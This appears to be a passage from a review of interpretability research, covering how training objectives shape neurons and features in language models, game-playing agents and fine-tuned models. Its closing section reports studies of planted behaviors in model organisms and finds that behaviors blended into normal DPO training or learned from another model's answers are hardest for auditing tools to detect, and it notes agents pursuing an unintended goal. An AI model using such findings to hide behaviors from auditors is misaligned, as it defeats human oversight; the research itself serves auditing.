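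BERT needed as many neurons as XLNet for each of the four tasks, though the researchers added neurons in steps of 1% of the model, so they would have missed small differences. T-ELMo and ELMo have similar objectives, but T-ELMo needed more than twice as many neurons for two of the tasks. In this comparison, the number of neurons seems to depend more on the model's architecture or size than on its objective.

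The objective may have more effect on how the neurons are arranged. XLNet's most informative neurons were more specialized than BERT's and came mostly from a few layers, while BERT's were spread over all its layers. However, the researchers compared models that others had already trained. BERT and XLNet were matched in size but not in training text, and BERT had also been trained to judge whether one sentence follows another.

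Dropout can also affect how many neurons carry a piece of information. Sajjad and colleagues cite a study of GloVe, a set of learned word vectors, that found specialized neurons for word frequency when training did not use dropout, and more neurons carrying the same information when it did. They also cite a comparison in which fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, needed two neurons to capture a grammatical property, while BERT needed up to 35. These two models differ in architecture as well as objective, because BERT's activations for a word depend on the rest of the sentence.

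Some studies, including those by Voita and colleagues and by Alajrami and Aletras, vary the objective while keeping the text and architecture fixed. But they compared or probed whole layers, so they can't show whether left-to-right prediction makes features more or less localized than filling in hidden words does. The neuron-level comparisons above don't have the same controls. A study could combine the two approaches by training matched models on each objective, then counting and naming their neurons.

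### What the extracted features leave out

Even for a single model, the list of known features is incomplete. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. This figure doesn't measure how many features are missing, because a feature that is active once in ten million tokens contributes almost nothing to the average variance. An SAE can therefore omit thousands of rare features and still reconstruct the activations well.

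Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely to have its own feature if it was common in the training text. It had an even chance when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion features in use to have that chance. A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of broader ones, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

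A bigger SAE also splits features from a smaller one. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest. A model therefore has no fixed number of features, so it is hard to say that one objective produces more of them than another.

Lamsiyah and colleagues list several reasons why an SAE might miss a feature. Its training data may contain too few examples, it may allow too many or too few active entries, or its encoder may compute poor values for them. Some properties may also occupy a curved surface or a space of several dimensions instead of a single direction. The survey cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which one type of SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active entries but only 23.4% with 50. Researchers can't calculate such a percentage for a language model because nobody has a list of its true features.

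A feature with an accurate name may also play no part in how the model normally reaches its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction with two components, one that tracks a concept but has no effect on the output and another that can affect the output but is usually inactive. Changing the activations along this direction carries information from the first component to the second, so the answer changes as expected, but through a route the model wasn't using. Redundancy can cause the opposite mistake, because removing a feature the model does use may have no effect if another part of the model can replace it.

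The survey recommends starting with a probe trained on labeled examples when researchers already know which property they want to predict. It suggests that neurons may be the right unit for a hypothesis about a specific part of the model. It describes SAEs as more useful for exploration, when researchers don't yet know which features to look for.

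## Reinforcement learning from scratch in games

An agent that learns from reward alone has no labels, captions or text to predict. It usually learns two outputs: a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and a value function, which estimates future reward. A feature is useful to the agent only if it improves one of these. Suppose that a game gives a reward of 1 for reaching a coin, and that each step of delay multiplies this reward by 0.999. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in $n$ steps, the correct value is

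$$V = 0.999^n,$$

which is 0.905 at 100 steps and 0.741 at 300. In a game that generates a new level every time, the background scenery doesn't help to predict $n$, so the network gains nothing by tracking it. If the agent plays the same few levels repeatedly, the scenery reveals which level it is in and how far away the coin is. The reward is the same in both cases, but a feature for scenery is useful only in the second.

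Unreadable features in such an agent could therefore come from the reward or from a narrow environment. Games are a good setting for separating these causes because the agents start from random weights, whereas language models that undergo reinforcement learning have already been pretrained.

### Objects in a CoinRun agent

In the video game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network on the game for about 2 billion steps, rewarding it only for collecting the coin. The network had no memory and saw one small image at a time. It failed fewer than 1% of levels.

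The researchers wanted to know which hidden features affected the value function. They treated the value as a function $F(a)$ of one layer's activations $a$ and gave each activation a share of the credit, called its attribution:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha.$$

The integral averages how sensitive the value is to activation $i$ as all the activations rise together from zero to their real levels. The attributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. Averaging matters when an activation's effect levels off. If $F(a) = \min(a, 1)$ and $a = 2$, the sensitivity at the endpoint is 0, so the activation would seem to contribute nothing. The average sensitivity over the path is 0.5, which gives the correct attribution of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

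They then grouped the attributions into directions across the layer's 32 neurons using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. Most of these directions lay close to a single neuron. The image patches that most activated each direction let the researchers recognize features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and the edges of boxes and platforms.

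Some features had different meanings in different parts of the screen. The coin feature also responded to a white square in the top left corner, where the game displays the agent's horizontal speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so the network could use one feature for both without confusing them.

Most of the readable features were in the third of the five convolutional layers. The researchers had simplified a standard design with 12 convolutional layers, which had spread the object features over several layers and mixed them with less readable ones. The third layer is therefore readable partly because of the architecture.

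To check the features' names, the researchers edited the weights so that the next layer could no longer detect a chosen direction $v$. This has the same effect as replacing the activations with

$$a' = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{v \cdot v}\, v.$$

Each agent then played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels it failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
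|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and had almost no effect on other failures. The other edit also caused some failures from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around. Neither feature was the network's only source of information. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. This was a higher rate than the edited agent's with visible buzzsaws, so the edited agent must still have detected many of them in some other way.

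### The diversity hypothesis

CoinRun randomizes how objects are arranged, and the readable layer was the one that represented objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorized the game's few color patterns. Later layers contained hard-to-decipher mixtures of objects, and the game's overall rules are also simple and fixed.

This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis: readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. When the data vary too much for a network to do well by memorizing particular cases, it needs features that generalize, which the researchers expect to be easier to read. They don't expect variety to always be enough, because a feature must also be relevant to the task.

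They tested the hypothesis by training agents on different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features from each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. Averaging their results gives:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable | Range over agents and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 4–53% |
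| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on. All the agents had the same reward and architecture, so the difference in their features must come from the number of training levels. But readability didn't always rise with performance on unseen levels. When the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, agents completed 11 percentage points more unseen levels, while the share of readable features fell slightly.

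The ratings also have problems. The raters could sometimes guess that an agent had trained on few levels because its value estimates rose smoothly. They stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, and they disagreed a lot. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The researchers describe the results as illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven.

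The scoring criteria may have exaggerated the trend. Raters considered whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense, and they treated background objects as irrelevant. But an agent that has memorized 100 levels can use the background to estimate its distance from the coin, so raters might have marked down a background feature even though it was easy to name.

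Another experiment counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. Researchers can visualize a neuron by starting with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to activate the neuron more. This produces recognizable patterns for an ImageNet classifier, but only clouds of color for the CoinRun agent. Retraining the agent with randomly generated characters and objects didn't help, and neither did adding noise to the images. The researchers think the agent can still play by spotting small groups of pixels. Variety may therefore produce readable features only if the task requires the network to deal with it, so the reward may matter too.

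### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible moves, and the network learns to predict the search's move probabilities and the result of the game, rather than simply to maximize reward.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Some concepts came from the scoring function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote 116 others. Each layer has 16,384 activations, one for each of its 256 neurons at each of the 64 squares. Like the elastic-net probes for translation models, these probes had a penalty on the absolute values of their weights, which favored probes that used few activations.

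After ten of the 20 layers, a probe could explain more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy rose in later layers. Many concepts became easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps, around the time that AlphaZero began to adopt standard openings. The largest errors in predicting the score included 12 positions where the prediction was too favorable to White, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen.

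These results show that human concepts can be recovered from a network that never learned from human play, but not that each concept has its own neuron. McGrath and colleagues think neurons specialize because the probes needed only a small number of activations. However, this kind of probe works poorly for concepts tied to a location. Suppose one neuron marks the position of the opponent's queen whenever it can be captured. The probe needs a weight for every square, but the penalty may leave it with weights only for the squares where captures are common. The score would then be low even though one neuron represents the whole concept. A high score can also mislead, because the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the concept.

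McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorization to extract 36 patterns from each layer without choosing concepts in advance. Some corresponded to possible moves or to the number of opposing pieces that could reach a square, but most of those in later layers remained unexplained. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people might not know. Four top grandmasters studied example positions to test whether people could understand and apply the concepts. People may thus be able to learn some features that have no established name, although the search covered only concepts that a sparse direction can represent.

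### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The puzzle game Sokoban provides stronger evidence about single neurons. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a bad move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent convolutional agent with three main layers of 32 neurons each. The agent had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

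Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would move when it next stepped onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Probes that read only the 32 activations at that square did almost as well as probes that also read the surrounding squares. Both did far better than probes trained on the agent's input, a symbolic description of the board. The predicted directions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute before moving.

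To check that the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues added the probes' directions to its activations in puzzles with a short route and a long one. Doing this in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts.

The probes located the plan on the board but used all 32 neurons to read it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined individual neurons in an agent with the same design and labeled 75 of the 96. Twenty represented future box movements and ten represented the agent's own movements, each in a particular direction. Another 29 combined several directions. Each direction had several neurons, partly because some tracked imminent moves and others tracked moves much later in the plan.

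They then changed activations to make the agent choose a different move:

| Plan information changed | Success using labeled neurons | Success using probe directions |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The labeled neurons worked slightly better than the probes for box movement and much better for agent movement. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to neurons that were correlated with the plan but didn't cause the move. They found the same kinds of neurons and planning mechanisms in four other agents trained from different random weights.

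The architecture probably helped these features line up with neurons. The agent's recurrent layers have gates that act on each neuron separately, like those in the network with the sentiment neuron. The layers that first process the image have no nonlinearity between them. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the individual weights there have no privileged basis, and they had to combine the weights of several layers to interpret them. Parts of the same network therefore differ in how easily people can read them, even though they were trained with the same reward.

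A network can also respond to part of the reward without having a feature for it. Each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, so short routes are better, but the neurons that represent the plan don't encode its length. The agent comes to prefer short routes because it extends possible routes by a few squares at a time, and a shorter route usually connects a box to its target first. Someone looking only for a "route length" feature would miss this mechanism.

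### Clusters of game states and robot movements

Newer work also looks for structure in whole situations. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) studied four games with randomly generated levels, including CoinRun. The researchers added a module that maps the agent's representation of each moment to a point in two dimensions and clusters the points. Fifteen people watched clips from each cluster and rated three statements about how interpretable the clusters were on a scale from 1 to 5. Across three games, seven of the nine average ratings were above 4.

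The conference version of *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2025) presents the module as a way to reveal how agents organize what they learn. But the module also changes the agent, because its loss is part of training and the policy receives the cluster as an input. According to the paper, joint training makes the clusters denser. A standard visualization of an ordinary agent showed no clear clusters. The ratings therefore don't show how much of this organization would arise from reward alone. Even if people can name a cluster of situations, it may involve many neurons they can't read.

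Robot policies are harder to interpret because their outputs are movements rather than words. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenVLA and π0.5, two models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Both models learned mainly by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, so the study provides evidence about features for action but not about reinforcement learning.

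Jin and colleagues identified important moments in the path of the robot's arm, grouped similar ones into events such as approaching or releasing an object, and looked for SAE features whose activity changed at those events. Switching off single features chosen this way reduced OpenVLA's success rate. In π0.5, single-feature edits to the part that processes images and language had little effect, but edits to the part that generates actions made the robot fail almost regardless of which scoring method was used to choose the features.

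The study also shows that reconstruction scores can be misleading for an agent. At one layer of OpenVLA, the SAE captured 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction reduced the success rate from 68% to zero. Small errors can change an action, and the robot then has to act from a different position. With the same replacement, π0.5 still succeeded in over 95% of attempts at every layer tested.

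### Reward or a narrow environment?

The evidence suggests that narrow environments, more than reward, make these agents' features unreadable. In the CoinRun experiment, agents trained on few levels had much less readable features than agents trained on many, even though the reward was the same. AlphaZero and the Sokoban agents, which encountered a wide variety of positions, also developed recognizable features without human labels. However, nobody compared them with matching agents trained on only a few positions.

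Later work has not tested the diversity hypothesis thoroughly. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* applied a similarly simplified network to Heist, a game about collecting keys, but focused on one environment and one architecture. DuPlessie, in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, trained SAEs on 24 agents that played Ms. Pacman, a much less varied game than CoinRun. Many of the features seemed readable, which is some evidence against the claim that variety is necessary. But DuPlessie inspected only a few features by hand, and 70–85% of the SAEs' entries never activated. The training also included random and repeated actions, which made the games more varied.

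There is also evidence that a varied game isn't enough to produce readable features. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward instead of playing the game. They reached a low test loss but didn't adequately represent the relevant features, and their predictions were badly wrong on unfamiliar images. In one case, adjusting an image's pixels raised the predicted reward from 9.8 to 1,217 and left the image close to noise. Predicting this reward requires recognizing when the agent reaches the coin, whereas playing well also requires tracking platforms and hazards. The objective may therefore explain why these networks had worse features than the CoinRun agent, although the networks and tests also differed.

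Readable features don't necessarily reveal what an agent has learned to pursue. In other experiments, agents trained with the coin at the end of the level learned to head for the end, and ran past the coin when it was somewhere else. This happened less often when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place. An auditor who found a coin feature in such an agent could easily conclude that the agent was seeking coins, and would have to move the coin to discover the mistake.

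## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on pretrained language models

Developers usually train a language model on several objectives in turn. They first pretrain it on next-token prediction, then post-train it to follow instructions, solve problems or refuse harmful requests. When AlexNet's training switched between classifying objects and classifying scenes, about half of its neurons kept the same concepts. Post-training could likewise replace many of a language model's features, or it could mostly change when the model uses them.

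Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to selected answers written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward for a math problem might be 1 for the correct final answer and 0 for anything else. GRPO, a common method, samples several answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

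Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The best-known version is direct preference optimization (DPO), with the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E} \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta m}\right), \qquad m = \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

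Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from that copy. The two models are identical at the start, so $m = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, $m = \log 4$, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to $\log 1.25 \approx 0.22$. DPO doesn't require a separate reward model or new answers from the model during training.

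### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after post-training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, compared with only 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly every weight matrix rather than confined to a separate part of the model. The changes to each matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they were not limited to a few directions.

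Part of the sparsity in weight updates comes from rounding. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighboring numbers grows with their size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the example of a weight of 0.01, which has to move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes. A typical training step moves it by about 0.000003, so the stored value may stay the same for a dozen steps while a more precise copy of the weight keeps changing. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured both copies in a model with 30 billion parameters. In all five of its reinforcement learning setups, the sparsity appeared at the conversion to bfloat16, not in the 32-bit update.

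In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a comparison designed for bfloat16 and still found that reinforcement learning left far more stored weights unchanged (36–92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6–18.8%). But when they raised the learning rate for reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity in its weight updates disappeared. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes changes large enough to be visible only in certain regions of each matrix, and that rounding hides the rest.

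The pretrained model seems to determine which regions of the network reinforcement learning changes. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same weights but were trained by reinforcement learning with different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 (the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. The extra overlap disappeared when they rotated parts of the model without changing its outputs.

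Mukherjee and colleagues think the updates are sparse mainly because the model trains on text close to what it would write anyway, so the reward may not be the cause. They also found sparse updates after supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers with the bad ones filtered out. Either way, a count of changed weights is poor evidence about features, because each feature depends on many weights, and small changes to a few of them could make it active much more often.

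### Comparing features with a crosscoder

Researchers can't compare two models by training a separate SAE on each and matching the entries by number, because entry 2,026 in one has no connection to entry 2,026 in the other. Lindsey and co-workers introduced crosscoders in 2024 partly to solve this problem. A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and produces one shared list of entries:

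$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^B h^B + W^T h^T + b\right).$$

$B$ stands for the base model and $T$ for the tuned one. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activations from the same list but with separate directions:

$$\hat{h}^B = c + \sum_i z_i d_i^B, \qquad \hat{h}^T = c + \sum_i z_i d_i^T.$$

If a feature matters only in the tuned model, the crosscoder can shrink $d_i^B$ to almost nothing. The relative norm measures this:

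$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^T \rVert}{\lVert d_i^B \rVert + \lVert d_i^T \rVert}.$$

In the following example, the layer has three neurons and the size of a direction is the sum of its absolute values.

| Feature | Direction in base model | Direction in tuned model | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Almost new | (0, 0.1, 0) | (0, 1.5, 0.4) | 1.9/2 = 0.95 |
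| Almost lost | (1.8, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2/2 = 0.1 |
| Moved to two neurons | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2/4 = 0.5 |

The last feature is on one neuron in the base model and two in the tuned model, but it gets the same score as the unchanged feature. The relative norm can therefore show whether a feature has appeared or disappeared, but not whether post-training has made it more or less localized.

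### Supervised and reinforcement learning on the same problems

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B each way on the same 47,000 math problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce full solutions written by a larger Qwen model. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own solutions and were rewarded through GRPO for correct final answers.

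Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both made the models better at math, but supervised fine-tuning sometimes damaged other abilities. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

In crosscoders trained on a middle layer, most features had a relative norm near 0.5 after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which means the base and tuned models shared them. Supervised fine-tuning also produced a substantial number of features above 0.8, some close to 1, and a smaller group close to 0 that the tuned model had largely lost. Reinforcement learning produced very few at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern, as did a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

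Shi and colleagues also compared the 50 features most specific to the tuned model across five stages of training. With supervised fine-tuning, many of the same features stayed in the top 50 from early on. With reinforcement learning, the top 50 shared almost no features from one stage to the next until near the end. Shi and colleagues interpret this turnover as slow, continuing change. It could also be noise, because each stage had its own crosscoder, and if few features are strongly specific to a model, small errors can reorder the top of the list.

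The difference between the two methods' results is probably real, but the methods differed in more than their objectives. Both used the same problems, but the supervised models learned from another model's writing, while the reinforcement learning models learned from their own. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues' result suggests fine-tuning a third model on its own correct solutions at the lower learning rate as a control. If that model also gained few new features, the source of the text or the learning rate would explain more of the difference than the objective would.

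Shi and colleagues also looked for features that help the reinforcement-trained models with tasks other than math. On five question-answering tests, they selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. They kept the features that were clearly more active in the trained model on all five tests, which left 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. They then set these features to zero in the trained models and fixed them at a high value in the base models. The table gives the change in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points, for Qwen3-4B and then Qwen2.5-7B. They did not use the last two tests in the table to choose the features.

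| Test | Trained model, features set to zero | Base model, features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 / −21.9 | +36.3 / +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 / −24.4 | +36.0 / +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 / −23.8 | +21.2 / +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 / −44.4 | +38.0 / +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 / −20.0 | +33.3 / +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 / −24.0 | +23.3 / +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 / −11.8 | +28.2 / +32.9 |

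These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the questions were selected so that the trained model starts with every one right and the base model with every one wrong. Any disturbance can therefore only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so if an edit made the base model switch at random to one of the other three every time, about a third of its answers would become correct. PIQA has only two options, so any switch from a wrong answer gives the right one. Repeating the edits with randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to these 50 or 16 features.

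Shi and colleagues selected the features by their effect on answers, not by the words that activate them, so the results don't show what the features represent or whether either kind of training produces features that people can name.

### Formatting features in a math model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) named some of the features that change. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math with GRPO and saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps, including the starting model. They then trained a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from all 13 checkpoints and kept it fixed, so each of its 12,288 features represents the same direction at every checkpoint. They defined a feature's drift as its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start.

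About ten features accounted for most of the change. The largest drift was 0.060 in layer 27, near the output, compared with 0.013 in layers 6 and 13. The features that became more active tracked arithmetic operators, the edges of blocks of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. Those that became less active tracked the people, objects and units in a problem, or the text connecting steps. The features that grew most in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were also mostly about formatting.

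The reward explains much of this. An answer earned it only if it was correct and inside a required tag or box. The original model solved 27.5% of the test problems but used the required format in only 9.2% of its answers, so it could have raised its score a great deal without solving any more problems. To test whether the formatting features were enough to produce this gain, Du and colleagues added their directions to the original model's activations in layer 27:

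| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The reported margins of error imply a test of 120 problems, so 19.2% and 17.5% correspond to 23 and 21 correct answers. The edited model therefore did about as well as the trained one. Adding random directions did not have this effect. When the researchers doubled the strength of the edit, the model stopped producing sensible answers.

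The researchers resumed training from the point where progress seemed to have stopped and continued for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. The model then used the required format 98.3% of the time and solved 40.8% of the problems, compared with 30.0% for the original model in the same comparison. This suggests that longer training improved its reasoning as well as its formatting, though a gap of 13 problems out of 120 could still be partly luck. The model learned formatting first, and about 86% of the total increase in feature activity had happened by step 50.

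Even where training improved the model's answers, it may have relied on features the base model already had. Du and colleagues studied a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and found 29 problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong on its most likely answer. The base model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. Removing a set of arithmetic features they had identified from a trained model reduced its accuracy on grade-school word problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point.

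Holding the arithmetic features at a fixed level in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The features stayed active while the trained model wrote a solution, but gradually faded in the base model. So the features existed before training, and training changed how long the model kept using them. An auditor who only compared lists of features would miss this change.

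*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces the tool use that reinforcement learning induced in a model to one crosscoder feature.

### Changes that these tools can miss

Both studies conclude that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts existing features, but this conclusion depends on the dictionaries' ability to pick up new ones. Du and colleagues' SAE could in principle contain new features, because its training data included the later versions of the model. But a feature that exists only in the last three of the 13 versions and is active on 1% of prompts would appear in about 0.2% of the training examples, so giving it a separate entry would do little to reduce the SAE's training loss.

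The SAE also left more than half of the variance in the activations unexplained, and this share rose from 52.1% to 53.9% during training. New features could be in that remainder. The researchers trained the SAE on activations from the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, so a feature that forms only in the middle of a solution would hardly appear in them. They describe a test on artificial data with known new features that could determine how sensitive the method is, but they report no results.

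A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained only on the original model has entries only for that model's features, so a new feature could show up only as a disturbance in the old ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applied such SAEs to a small Gemma model before and after supervised fine-tuning on four tasks. The raw activations hardly seemed to change, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but the similarity between the lists of SAE entries fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer. These results are compatible because, at a cosine similarity of 0.96, the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is still 28% of its length, which is enough to push many entries above or below their thresholds.

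Like an SAE, a crosscoder can leave out rare features and still reconstruct the activations well. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that this makes it more likely to miss the features that fine-tuning on a narrow task adds. Suppose a new feature adds 5 to the activations on one token in 10,000. Ignoring it adds $25/10{,}000 = 0.0025$ to the average squared error. Ignoring a shared feature that adds only 1, but on one token in 100, adds 0.01. Because the crosscoder has a limited number of active entries, it reduces the error more by keeping the shared feature.

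Their version reserves some entries for differences between the models and adds a second loss,

$$L_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^T - h^B) - \sum_{i \in N} z_i \left(d_i^T - d_i^B\right) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the set of reserved entries. They tested it on ten models with narrow, deliberately trained behaviors, such as a belief in false facts or a refusal to say a secret word. In each case, changing one of the few entries most specific to the tuned model changed the behavior, and earlier crosscoders did not find entries with comparable effects. None of the ten models learned from reward, so it is unclear how many more features this method would find after reinforcement learning.

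Kassem and colleagues also warn that a penalty on the sum of activations, which Shi and colleagues used, can distort the directions a crosscoder learns and make shared features look specific to one model. A standard crosscoder may therefore miss some new features and count some shared features as new. Shi and colleagues used the same kind of crosscoder for both training methods, so the contrast between the methods is more trustworthy than the number of new features for either one.

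### Finding a planted behavior

Researchers often test auditing tools on model organisms, models they have trained to show an unusual behavior. Since they know the behavior, they can check whether a tool reveals it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a behavior is trained into a model affects how easy it is to find. The study used two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three harmless behaviors: giving false advice about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

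The researchers planted each behavior in seven ways. Six added a stage after normal training: DPO, supervised fine-tuning on conversations that showed the behavior, or supervised fine-tuning on documents that described it, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh repeated OLMo's original DPO stage but changed some of its preference pairs to favor the behavior, which is closer to how a model might learn an unwanted behavior by accident.

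A stronger behavior is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions showed it about equally often. For example, the OLMo models gave false cake advice in roughly 23–31% of relevant answers. They also checked that the behavior rarely appeared on other topics.

Their main tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. They ran the altered model and its original on 20 unrelated prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other and gave the oracle the difference. Another language model, which wasn't given the behavior, used the descriptions to guess what the training had changed. With both this tool and another that amplified the same kind of difference and examined the resulting text, the change in the blended DPO version was the hardest or second hardest to identify in essentially every case.

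The researchers also made "student" models by training one base model on answers from an altered version of the other. On average, these were much harder to identify than the directly trained models:

| How the model acquired the behavior | Correctly identified with the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, blended into the normal DPO stage | 10.8% |
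| Answers from another model, average | 16.3% |
| Answers from a DPO-trained model | 5.6% |
| Answers from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Answers from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |

All the students learned by supervised fine-tuning, so the large differences between them can't come from their own loss function. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are often easy to find because the training text is unnatural in style. A student learns the behavior only from another model's ordinary answers, so it may be harder to find.

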